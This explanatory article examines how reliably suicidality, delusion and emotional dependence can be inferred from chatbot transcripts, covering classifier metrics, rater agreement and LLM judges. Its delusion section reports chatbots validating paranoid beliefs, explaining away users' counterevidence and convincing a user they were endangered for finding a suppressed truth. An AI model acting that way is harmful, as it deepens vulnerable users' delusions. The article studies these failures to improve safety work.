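# How reliably mental state can be inferred from chat transcripts for safety intervention

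## What a chat transcript can and cannot show about a person

Inferring mental state from a chat transcript means judging from someone's stored conversations with a chatbot whether that person is unwell and possibly in danger. Companies that run chatbots now do this automatically, because some of their users write while suicidal, deluded, or so attached to the chatbot that the rest of their life suffers. A company that concludes from the text, often only a few lines of it, that a user is in trouble can display a helpline number, change the chatbot's replies or, in an extreme case, call the emergency services.

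Suppose someone types, "What do people usually write in a goodbye letter to their family?" The sender might be planning to die that night, might be a novelist, or might have a friend who has just admitted to drafting such a letter. This one line shows that someone wanted to know what such letters contain, and when they asked, but a reader can only guess whether anyone means to write one.

More text makes a guess about someone's mental state more accurate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress, which sometimes appear in a separate conversation. An earlier message about chapter twelve of a novel would make a request less worrying, though a fictional frame doesn't rule out distress. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM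 Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One of them began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character.

Such ambiguities became a practical problem for chatbot companies in 2025. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) lists some of the reported cases. In April 2025, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT that included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. In August, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after months in which ChatGPT appeared at several points to validate his paranoid beliefs about her. Moore and colleagues recount that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November, alleging dependency, delusions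 and suicide, and that 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December to demand safeguards.

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a small AI model that was already scanning active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm also covers people who want advice on helping someone else. By design, all three imagined senders of the goodbye-letter message could therefore see the same banner with crisis contacts. The banner does the novelist very little harm, so the company does not need to know which sender it has, but anyone who proposed sending an ambulance would.

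### Expression, state, risk and benefit

Moving from a message to a useful response takes four separate inferences: that the text expresses a mental state, such as a wish to die; that the writer is really in that state; that the state puts them at risk of harm; and that some intervention open to the company would leave them better off than doing nothing.

Going from a message to a helpful intervention takes four inferences, about what the message expresses, the writer's mental state, their risk, and whether the intervention would help. Each needs different evidence. Agreement between readers can establish that a message expresses a wish to die, but they would agree just as readily about a line spoken by a novelist's character. Establishing the writer's mental state requires comparing the text with outside evidence, such as an interview or a questionnaire. Establishing risk requires following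 up to learn what happened to people, and establishing benefit requires comparing people who received the intervention with similar people who did not. If each inference were correct 80% of the time, given that the previous one was correct, all four would be correct about 40% of the time.

Even in favourable conditions, much of a person's state goes unexpressed in conversation. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026) paired transcripts of 245 visits to ear, nose and throat specialists with 273 questionnaires on voice, cough and swallowing, which patients had typically completed shortly before the visit. GPT-5, a large language model (LLM), then inferred each questionnaire answer from the transcript alone and was told to abstain where it found no direct evidence. It abstained on 63% of the items. The scores it did give differed from the patients'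 own by about one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and tended to be too low.

Careless reading by the model probably does not explain much of this. One of the researchers checked 120 of the model's scores and abstentions against the transcripts and found support for all of them, although a single checker could have missed errors. Patients had not mentioned much of what they had ticked on the form, and the missing items were often social and emotional, such as embarrassment or feeling left out of conversations. A clinician was asking about symptoms in these visits, whereas a person chatting at home gets such questions only if the chatbot asks them. Trouble swallowing is very different from psychosis, so the exact figures may not carry over.

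Mental state is also an unreliable guide to suicide risk. Expressed suicidal thoughts are weak evidence that someone will die by suicide, and the absence of such statements offers little reassurance. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Only about 41% of those who died had expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment. Among people who had expressed them, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of about nine years. The pooled figures are rough because the studies differ widely, and some people may have survived because they spoke and someone responded. McHugh and colleagues still treat suicidal thoughts as a sign of significant distress that calls for careful assessment.

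A company could correctly identify a suicidal user and then make things worse by how it responds. Some chatbots abruptly end a conversation when suicide comes up. Morrin points to research on psychotherapy, where ending too early is associated with poorer outcomes, and on crisis lines, where an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery. Morrin concedes that this research does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

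### Symptoms, diagnoses and risks

Much confusion in this area comes from treating symptoms, diagnoses and risks as the same thing. A symptom is a feature of someone's mental life or behaviour, such as hearing voices or holding a delusion, though psychiatrists often reserve "symptom" for what the patient reports and use "sign" for what the examiner observes. A diagnosis names a disorder. To make one, a clinician normally needs to find several features together, know roughly how long they have lasted, and rule out other causes such as drugs. A risk is the chance that a particular harm will happen within a particular period.

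A person's symptoms, daily functioning, risk of harm and diagnosis cannot be reliably inferred from one another. A man may be certain that his neighbours are watching him and still go to work, sleep well and threaten nobody. In Morrin's account of psychiatric practice, some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while patients whose thinking seems out of touch with reality may endanger no one. Moore and colleagues write of "AI delusions" and avoid the popular term "AI psychosis" because a delusion is a symptom, whereas psychosis suggests a diagnosis. They had no official diagnoses for most of their participants, and they warn that their labels describe what occurred in these logs and cannot be used to tell deluded users from others.

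OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) names three areas in which the company tries to recognise trouble, and research on chatbot harm has largely concentrated on the same three. They give three targets for judging transcripts.

- A delusion is a fixed, usually false belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it, for instance that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts.
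- A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person is thinking of ending their life and may soon act on it.
- Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, duties or well-being; OpenAI calls it emotional reliance.

The evidence a reader needs from a transcript depends on the condition being assessed. To call a belief fixed, a reader has to see the person dismiss counterevidence, which a chatbot that agrees with everything never offers. A suicidal crisis matters mainly because of what may happen next, which a transcript can't contain. Judging dependence requires knowing about the person's life offline, and hours of affectionate messages may not show whether they also have a marriage, a job and weekend plans.

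### What an interview has that a log lacks

Psychiatrists describe a patient's mental state using the mental status examination. *From observation to evidence* (Oyesanya and Correll, 2026) describes it as psychiatry's counterpart to the physical examination. The examination covers appearance, behaviour, emotional expression, mood, speech, the flow and content of thought, cognition, and insight, meaning how far the patient recognises that something may be wrong. It relies heavily on being present, because most of the findings are things the examiner notices. A chat transcript preserves what a person reported thinking and feeling, and some trace of how well their sentences connect, but not their grooming, restlessness, facial expression, or pace and tone of speech.

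A clinician's other great advantage is being able to ask questions. The American Psychiatric Association recommends that an initial evaluation cover mood, anxiety, thinking, perception, past trauma and psychiatric history (Armstrong, 2016, *APA Updates Guidelines on Psychiatric Evaluation in Adults*). If the patient has suicidal ideas, it recommends that the clinician also find out what the patient intends to do, whether they have the means, what is driving the wish to die and what reasons they see for living. A clinician shown the goodbye letter would first ask whose it was. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Click to consult*, a 2025 study of psychiatric assessment by video, described also speaking to relatives and other people in the community when assessing patients in hospital emergency departments.

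*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for clinicians to ask about why a patient talks to a chatbot, what it is like when the chatbot is unavailable, and what has happened to the patient's sleep, work and relationships, because similar patterns of use can mean quite different things depending on the motive. The paper presents the framework as a teaching aid, and nobody has yet validated it, but its questions are a reasonable guide to what a chat log usually leaves out.

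Morrin concludes, "We cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript." Two people can write much the same words while one is agitated and rigid in their conviction and the other is settled and open to doubt. Morrin wants researchers to also measure how certain people feel after a conversation, whether they would still consider counterevidence, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. The argument is based on clinical experience, and "reliably" allows for readings that are better than chance but not good enough to act on.

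Logs also have advantages over a mental status examination, which covers only one occasion. A log may contain months of verbatim messages, many of them written at the moment of distress. Hudon and colleagues note that some people tell a chatbot things they would hesitate to tell anyone else. Interviews are also fallible, since clinicians who examine the same patient show only fair to moderate agreement on the diagnosis, according to figures cited by Oyesanya and Correll. A chatbot can also ask a question while the person is still there, unlike someone who reads the log a month later. When Anthropic tests Claude on long conversations about suicide, one of the behaviours it checks is whether Claude asks clarifying questions.

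### Who does the judging

Research and practice use four kinds of judge. Lay raters are people without clinical training who apply written definitions to messages. Clinicians have experience with patients, but a chat log lacks most of the information they would normally use. An LLM annotator is a large language model that researchers prompt with the same definitions, usually because there is too much text for people to read. A live classifier runs inside the product during the conversation, so it must judge before the conversation ends. A flag is a decision by any of these judges that a message, a transcript or a user meets some criterion for concern.

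Moore and colleagues prompted a version of Google's Gemini to decide which of 28 descriptions, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", fitted each of the 391,562 messages in their chat logs. The model saw each message along with the three before it. Seven of the researchers then labelled a sample of 560 messages with the same limited context. Agreement among the researchers, and between them and the model, was moderate or slightly better. The research team, which included a psychiatrist, could not question the people who had written the messages.

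### How to measure whether a flag is right

To say how accurate a judge is, researchers compare its flags with a judgement or measurement that they have decided to trust, which they call the reference standard. It might be a clinician's label, a questionnaire or a later event such as a hospital admission. Take 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which are true cases by the reference standard, and a classifier that produces these results:

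| | True cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flags that are true cases (80 of 170, or 47%). The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the condition (10%).

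So the classifier in the table, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is wrong about more than half of the people it flags. Non-cases outnumber cases nine to one, so among 1,000 people it correctly flags 80 of the 100 cases but also flags 90 of the 900 non-cases. Precision falls further as the base rate falls, and the conditions at issue are much rarer than one in ten among chatbot users. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The classifier is right about 890 of the 1,000 people, while one that never flagged anybody would be right about 900 without finding a single case.

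Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for raising a flag. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Moore and colleagues had their model rate each possible match from 0 to 10. They accepted scores of seven or more for most descriptions but required nine for those concerning harm, to limit false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its own detection has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the conversations it is looking for.

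AUC summarises a classifier's performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. McHugh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.68 for expressed suicidal thoughts as a predictor of later suicide. Because AUC compares one case with one non-case, it doesn't reflect how rare cases are, and a classifier with an excellent AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

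The meaning of all these numbers depends on the reference standard. Two members of Moore's team read all 81 messages that the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69, a precision of 85%. For violent thoughts, they confirmed 82 of 133, or 62%. The readers judged only the text and had no measure of what the writers felt, so these percentages describe what the messages expressed. The percentages also don't show the model's sensitivity, because the team could not hand-label all of the hundreds of thousands of messages that the model had not flagged. When the reference standard is another reading of the same text, as it was here, it can be no more reliable than the agreement among the readers.

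## Agreement between raters

A classifier that learns from people's labels has no clear target if those people disagree. Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags 20 for suicidal thoughts, but only 10 transcripts appear on both lists. A classifier that copied the first clinician perfectly would miss half of the second clinician's cases, and half of its flags would be false alarms by the second clinician's judgement.

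Even if the two clinicians agreed, they could both be wrong. Both might flag the novelist who asked about goodbye letters, because neither can see the manuscript. Regier and colleagues (2013) use fever as an example in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. Doctors can agree closely about who has a fever even though the patients have different diseases. Disagreement is more informative, because two readers who give opposite answers to the same question cannot both be right unless they understood it differently.

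### Correcting for chance

The two clinicians agree on 980 of the 1,000 transcripts, or 98%, because they both flag 10 and both leave 970 alone. That sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 20 transcripts at random would agree on about 96%. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

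When two clinicians each flag 2% of transcripts, chance agreement is the probability that both flag a transcript (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004) plus the probability that neither does (0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604), or 0.9608. If they agree on 98% of transcripts, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A third clinician who flagged nothing would also agree with each of the others 98% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

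Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters and Fleiss's kappa among several. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of raters and for labels or scores.

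All these measures become unstable when there are few positive cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians independently rated 94 items from chatbot conversations. The paper reports raw agreement beside each kappa and marks several kappas as fragile, including one from a pilot round with a single positive item among 19. If two raters both spot the only positive item in 19, their kappa is 1. If one of them misses it, they still agree on 18 items, but kappa falls to 0. Recalculating the results with the second clinician's labels in place of the first's reversed none of the paper's conclusions, although one error rate moved by almost 10 percentage points.

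### Judging the person and judging the reply

Researchers can ask raters whether the person in a transcript is unwell or whether the chatbot replied well, and raters may agree on one question but not the other. Two clinicians might disagree about whether the sender of the goodbye-letter message was suicidal but agree that "Who is the letter for?" was a good reply. They might also agree that a sender was suicidal but disagree about whether the chatbot should have given a helpline number immediately.

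The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental-health situations. The figures don't measure how often the clinicians would have agreed that a user was psychotic or suicidal.

OpenAI described this reliability as "fair" but did not publish a kappa, and the same percentage agreement can correspond to very different kappas. Suppose two raters agree on 75% of replies. If each calls half of the replies desirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50. If each calls 80% of them desirable, chance agreement is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and kappa is 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. OpenAI chose challenging conversations for the review, which probably made the verdicts more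 evenly split than in ordinary traffic, so the actual kappa may be closer to 0.50.

### Why two groups of clinicians got opposite results

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found very poor agreement among psychiatrists rating chatbot replies. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four LLMs. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.087 for whether the chatbot made its limits clear to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

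These ICCs may exaggerate the disagreement. If four capable LLMs all write fairly good replies, small differences in taste between raters can outweigh the differences in quality between replies, and the ICC will be low even when the scores are close. The psychiatrists' overall averages all lay between 3.6 and 4.2, and the average deviation among their scores for a reply was about half a point.

A narrow range of quality cannot explain the raters' disagreement over how well the replies handled the chatbot's limits, though. Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was −0.203, and a value below zero means that the raters disagreed more than they would have by chance. Expert C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. The two experts consistently applied different rules. Expert C explained in an interview that a reply could earn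 a high score only by expressly reminding the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

Raters also disagreed more on the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The gap is small, but the researchers' tests suggest the difference between suicide and ADHD is not due to chance.

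Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They work mainly at Spring Health, a mental-health company that developed VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. LLMs played ten fictional users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts. On each point, they could choose "best practice", "high potential for harm" or a middle label for behaviour that was imperfect but unlikely to hurt anyone. They could also mark the point as irrelevant if the user had shown no sign of risk.

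Any two clinicians chose the same label about 83% of the time. Because they spread their ratings over four labels, the clinicians would have agreed by chance only about 28% of the time, which is why alpha was as high as 0.77. But in 27.5% of disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

The written rubric probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The clinicians at Spring Health worked through 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear question about safety, and the worst behaviour they found determined the label. Jafari's psychiatrists had written descriptions for every score but had to judge matters of degree, such as how warm a reply was. The clinicians also did not need to agree on the question that divided Experts A and C, because under the VERA-MH rubric a chatbot that fails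 to remind the user that it is an AI cannot get the top rating for respecting its limits.

Agreement also depends on the material being rated. Both studies used invented users, but the VERA-MH conversations could run to 20 turns and all tested the response to one kind of risk. Jafari's psychiatrists saw one reply at a time, across ten kinds of risk, and knew almost nothing about the user. Expert B described having to picture the recipient and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The VERA-MH conversations also varied more in quality. Clinicians' ratings were "best practice" in 31% of cases and "high potential for harm" in 24%, so the differences were easier to agree on. Real conversations are likely to be harder to rate, and Moore and colleagues found only moderate or slightly better agreement when they labelled real logs.

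Finally, the raters' backgrounds and training differed between studies. The six clinicians at Spring Health shared an employer and practised together, and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback. Jafari's team deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and outlooks. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), in which psychiatrists rated the severity of suicide risk in written posts, had no training round because the researchers wanted to know whether their written guide would work for a clinician who had not helped to write it. They argued that practice would pull the raters towards the author's own interpretation of the guide. The 0.77 for VERA-MH therefore reflects agreement among trained colleagues, and clinicians who used the same rubric without training would probably agree less.

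An earlier trial of VERA-MH suggests that agreement between raters depends heavily on the procedure. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations, and their ratings matched only 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected risk and 36% on whether it had acted appropriately. The developers revised the test after public comments. The later study also used different raters and conversations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better rubric.

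Bentley and colleagues also asked the clinicians to estimate the fictional user's suicide risk from the conversation alone, and 71.6% of their ratings matched the level in the script. Of the 59 ratings that didn't match, 53 were too low. The clinicians' ratings of how openly the user disclosed distress matched the script only 36.5% of the time. The LLMs that played the users may have caused these mismatches, since an LLM told to play someone at high risk may not have conveyed that risk.

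### LLM judges

Researchers have also tested whether an LLM gives the ratings that clinicians would. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o applied the same rubric and reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority verdict. That is higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but a majority verdict varies less than an individual's. When GPT-4o was counted as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, about the same as among the clinicians alone.

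GPT-4o also agreed almost perfectly with itself when it rated the conversations five times (alpha 0.98), but it could have made the same mistakes each time. The four LLMs in the study missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the majority of clinicians had put at "high potential for harm".

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, ran a similar test on replies to people with psychosis. They adapted 16 messages from published case descriptions, collected a reply to each from four chatbots, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Two human raters reached a kappa of 0.80 and then settled their differences by discussion. The best LLM scored 0.75 against the agreed answers, the worst scored 0.56, and a majority vote of three LLMs scored 0.74.

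Averages like these hide large differences between questions. The three-LLM vote almost always matched the human raters on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help (kappa 0.97), which a reader can check by looking for the suggestion. Agreement was much lower on whether a reply had embellished the delusion (0.34), which requires interpretation. The two human raters had no clinical training, although clinicians had helped write the questions. Every message in the test came from a description of someone with psychosis, so the results do not show whether an LLM could tell a deluded person from anyone else.

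High agreement also does not show that a rubric is right. Reese's criteria penalize a reply that challenges a delusion, gives advice beyond a referral or encourages the person to keep talking. OpenAI's published example of a good reply does all three. It tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal their thoughts, lists some grounding exercises and says, "Let's keep talking." Two groups of raters, each using one of these standards, could agree perfectly within their group and still reach opposite verdicts on that reply.

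### How well clinicians agree face to face

Agreement about transcripts needs a yardstick, and psychiatric diagnosis in person is the obvious one. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, in 2013, it tested draft diagnoses at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Regier and colleagues report these kappas, which combine results from different centres where more than one centre tested a diagnosis:

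| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (in children) | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 |

The results also varied widely between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. When clinicians in the trials rated individual symptoms, they rated psychosis reliably in adults but were less consistent about suicide, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

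Raters who read the same transcript should agree more than clinicians who interview a patient separately. As Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, explained in 2012, a patient may present differently on different days, and having all the raters review the same material removes that source of disagreement. So if two readers of a chat log reach a kappa of 0.46, as interviewers did for schizophrenia, their judgements probably differ more than the interviewers' did.

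Standardised interviews, in which every patient gets the same questions, do better, though a chatbot company rarely has anything like one to work from. Weiyi Xie and colleagues found an overall kappa of 0.69 across 46 studies in which people had such an interview more than once (HealthDay, *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses*, 2026). By condition, kappa ranged from 0.55 for psychoses without a major mood disorder, such as schizophrenia, to 0.74 for bipolar disorder (NovoPsych, *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*).

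Researchers disagree about whether these figures are good enough. Regier and colleagues called any kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". On the scale that Jafari and colleagues used, the same range is "fair", and on the one that Reese and colleagues used, it is "moderate". In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the manual's third edition, and two colleagues objected to a lower bar for psychiatry. They pointed out that researchers studying skin lesions in children had described a reliability of 0.39–0.43 as "poor". A report that gives only the adjective is therefore hard to interpret.

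### Error or an unclear category

Helena Kraemer, who helped design the DSM-5 trials, told Psychiatric News that if two clinicians give a patient different diagnoses, "at least one of them has to be wrong." If disagreement is error, averaging several raters' scores should reduce that error. In Jafari's study, the ICC for all the scores together was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of all three. By the same arithmetic, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the level usually considered excellent. However, averaging only reduces errors that raters make independently, so a mistake they all share would remain.

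Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging scores when experts hold different principles. On the chatbot's limits, Expert A's average score was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. A model trained on the midpoint, about 3, would learn a standard that neither expert holds. The researchers also argue that training the experts further would not help, because one of them would have to give up a defensible position.

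The evidence for this is strong on the chatbot's limits, where the scores and the interviews match closely, but weaker elsewhere. The study had only three psychiatrists, and each scored every reply once, so it cannot show how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier score, which would be the most direct measure of error. The interviews also took place after the scoring, and people explaining their scores may describe a more coherent philosophy than the one they used. The researchers point to Expert C's high harm scores as further evidence of a consistent outlook, but the paper describes a high score on those scales as good in one place and as harmful in another.

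Researchers can adjust for raters who are consistently strict or lenient. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians scored chatbot replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers subtracted each clinician's average from their scores before comparing them. This is reasonable for comparing chatbots with one another. But a classifier in a live product must decide whether a particular user crosses a threshold, and the number of users it flags depends on the strictness that this adjustment removes.

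The right remedy for disagreement between raters depends on what they disagree about. A company can settle a question of policy, such as whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is an AI, by writing a rule into the rubric. A rule can also make raters agree on a question of fact, such as whether a particular person has a delusion, but their shared answer may be wrong. If they had to treat every claim of persecution as delusional, they would all misjudge a person who really was being followed.

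Clinicians who listen carefully and hear the same things can still disagree because of how diagnostic categories are defined. Major depression had a kappa of only 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial that accompanied the results, attributes this partly to criteria that cover both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. Disorders also overlap. Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in a patient whose symptoms another clinician attributes entirely to PTSD.

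Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers keep each expert's rating and treat strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. Their advice also makes sense when raters disagree because the text leaves something out. If three of five clinicians thought the goodbye-letter message came from someone at risk, "three out of five" would be a more accurate label than "at risk". A classifier trained on such labels could mark the message as ambiguous, and the chatbot could ask who the letter is for.

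## Delusion

People can write things that are untrue, or even impossible, without being deluded. A delusion also has to be fixed, or "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" in the DSM definition that Moore and colleagues quote. Clinicians traditionally also check whether other members of the person's culture or religion would ordinarily accept the belief. So a rater has to judge how implausible the belief is, how convinced the person is, whether good evidence would change their mind, and whether the people around them share it.

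Of the features of a delusion, implausible content is the easiest to judge from a transcript because it appears in the text. Phrases like "I know" or "I guess" give some indication of conviction, but people often write more confidently than they feel. If the chatbot keeps agreeing, they also have little reason to hedge, and the transcript rarely shows how they respond to contrary evidence. Cultural context is often missing too, because few people mention which of their beliefs their family or congregation shares.

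A sincere belief that nobody else shares may not be a clinical problem. Delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a follow-up on the same chat logs, that clinically significant delusions involve greater preoccupation, conviction and distress. A log can be good evidence of preoccupation. For example, one participant's archive holds 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day including the chatbot's replies.

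Moore's team used a simpler test than the clinical one. Their label "the user demonstrates delusional thinking" applies when someone explicitly endorses an impossible or extremely implausible idea and seems to mean it, even if the belief isn't fixed. None of their ten labels for users' messages records whether a person resisted counterevidence. The closest label is for chatbot messages that explain counterevidence away. Human raters agreed on that label slightly less often than chance would predict (kappa −0.07), although no message in the sample of 20 received it from a majority of raters.

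### Four hard cases

Role-play can be mistaken for delusion. In one example from the codebook, a user claims to have designed a device "to get more out of a system than you put in". The correct label is fiction, because in the previous message a fictional scientist recoils and asks what the device was for. Read alone, the claim looks like a sincere belief in perpetual motion. Raters and the LLM saw only three earlier messages, so they could easily have mislabeled the claim if the story had begun ten messages before and nobody had named a character since.

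A longer excerpt would solve that problem but would not help much when a person drifts from fiction into belief. One participant discussed science fiction with the chatbot and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers, writing, "And yet my powers are limited here." Another wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet and eventually identified it with a being from the texts. There may be no single message at which such a person stopped pretending. Moore's team revised their instructions many times to help the LLM separate role-play from sincere statements, and they say it still makes mistakes. The chatbot could ask whether they are still writing the story, but a person who half believes it might not know.

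The statement "God has chosen me to carry a message" is ordinary in some churches. Moore's team told raters not to count commonly held beliefs, such as astrology and the common religions, as delusions, even if they may be false. This rule is a rough substitute for asking about the person's culture. Raters have to decide what counts as common, so members of a small or unfamiliar faith are more likely to be labeled delusional than members of a large one.

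Researchers also draw the line in different places. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, counts divination such as tarot reading among the ways a chatbot can distort someone's view of reality. A chat about horoscopes might therefore be harmless under one scheme and a concern under another. One of Moore's participants tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unify figures from several religions. Every founder of a religion starts with a belief that nobody else shares, so the cultural test could class any of them as delusional. A psychiatrist could ask relatives whether the person had changed suddenly, but a log that begins after the change contains no earlier messages for comparison. Morrin adds that some users report a "spiritual awakening" that psychiatry does not recognise as an illness but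 that can still be destabilising.

About half of Moore's participants developed pseudoscientific theories, some of them about travelling faster than light. One came to believe they had invented a way of seeing into the future and decided to notify space agencies. The belief rested on the chatbot's erroneous explanation of physics. Someone who trusts a wrong answer from a source they think is knowledgeable is mistaken, and most people would drop the idea once a physicist showed them the error. To call the belief a delusion, a reader of the transcript would have to know that this person wouldn't drop it.

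The logs seldom show whether a user's belief would hold up against contrary evidence, because the chatbots tended to weaken that evidence. When one user's first attempt to confirm an idea failed, the chatbot replied that the failure did not mean the idea was wrong. In another log, a user discussing whether AI is sentient cited articles and the views of people they knew as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered a suppressed truth. The user had at least been willing to look for evidence against the belief, which suggests that the belief was not already fixed.

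A true but unlikely claim can look like a delusion in a transcript. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. If she had typed that into a chatbot, a reader with only the transcript might well have suspected persecutory delusions, in which people believe that others are plotting against them, but the lawsuit describes the ex-boyfriend as the deluded one.

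Implausibility is a particularly poor sign of delusion when a user reports being stalked, because stalking is fairly common and stalkers do odd things. A clinician would look for a police report or speak to a friend, but a chatbot company has only the user's account. A wrong flag could also be unusually harmful if the user's stalker is already telling people that she is mentally ill, because she would then hear the same thing from the chatbot.

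### How well raters and an LLM could label the logs

Moore's team had three people label each of the 560 messages it checked. Agreement among the raters was moderate to substantial (Fleiss's kappa 0.613), and the LLM agreed with the human majority almost as well (Cohen's kappa 0.566). All the raters had worked on the project and knew the codebook, so outsiders would probably agree less.

These averages cover labels of very different difficulty. The appendix gives a kappa for each of the 28, and the table shows a selection:

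| Label | LLM and human majority | Among human raters |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| User expresses violent thoughts | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| **User demonstrates delusional thinking** | **0.40** | **0.53** |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 0.24 | 0.17 |
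| Chatbot expresses friendship | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Raters agree when a message states the mental state almost explicitly. "I have no one to talk to" directly expresses isolation, so a rater has little to infer. For delusional thinking, a rater has to judge both how implausible an idea is and whether the writer means it. The individual figures are rough because each rests on only 20 messages. If the LLM had been right about one more of the 20 messages rated for delusional thinking, its kappa would have been 0.50 instead of 0.40.

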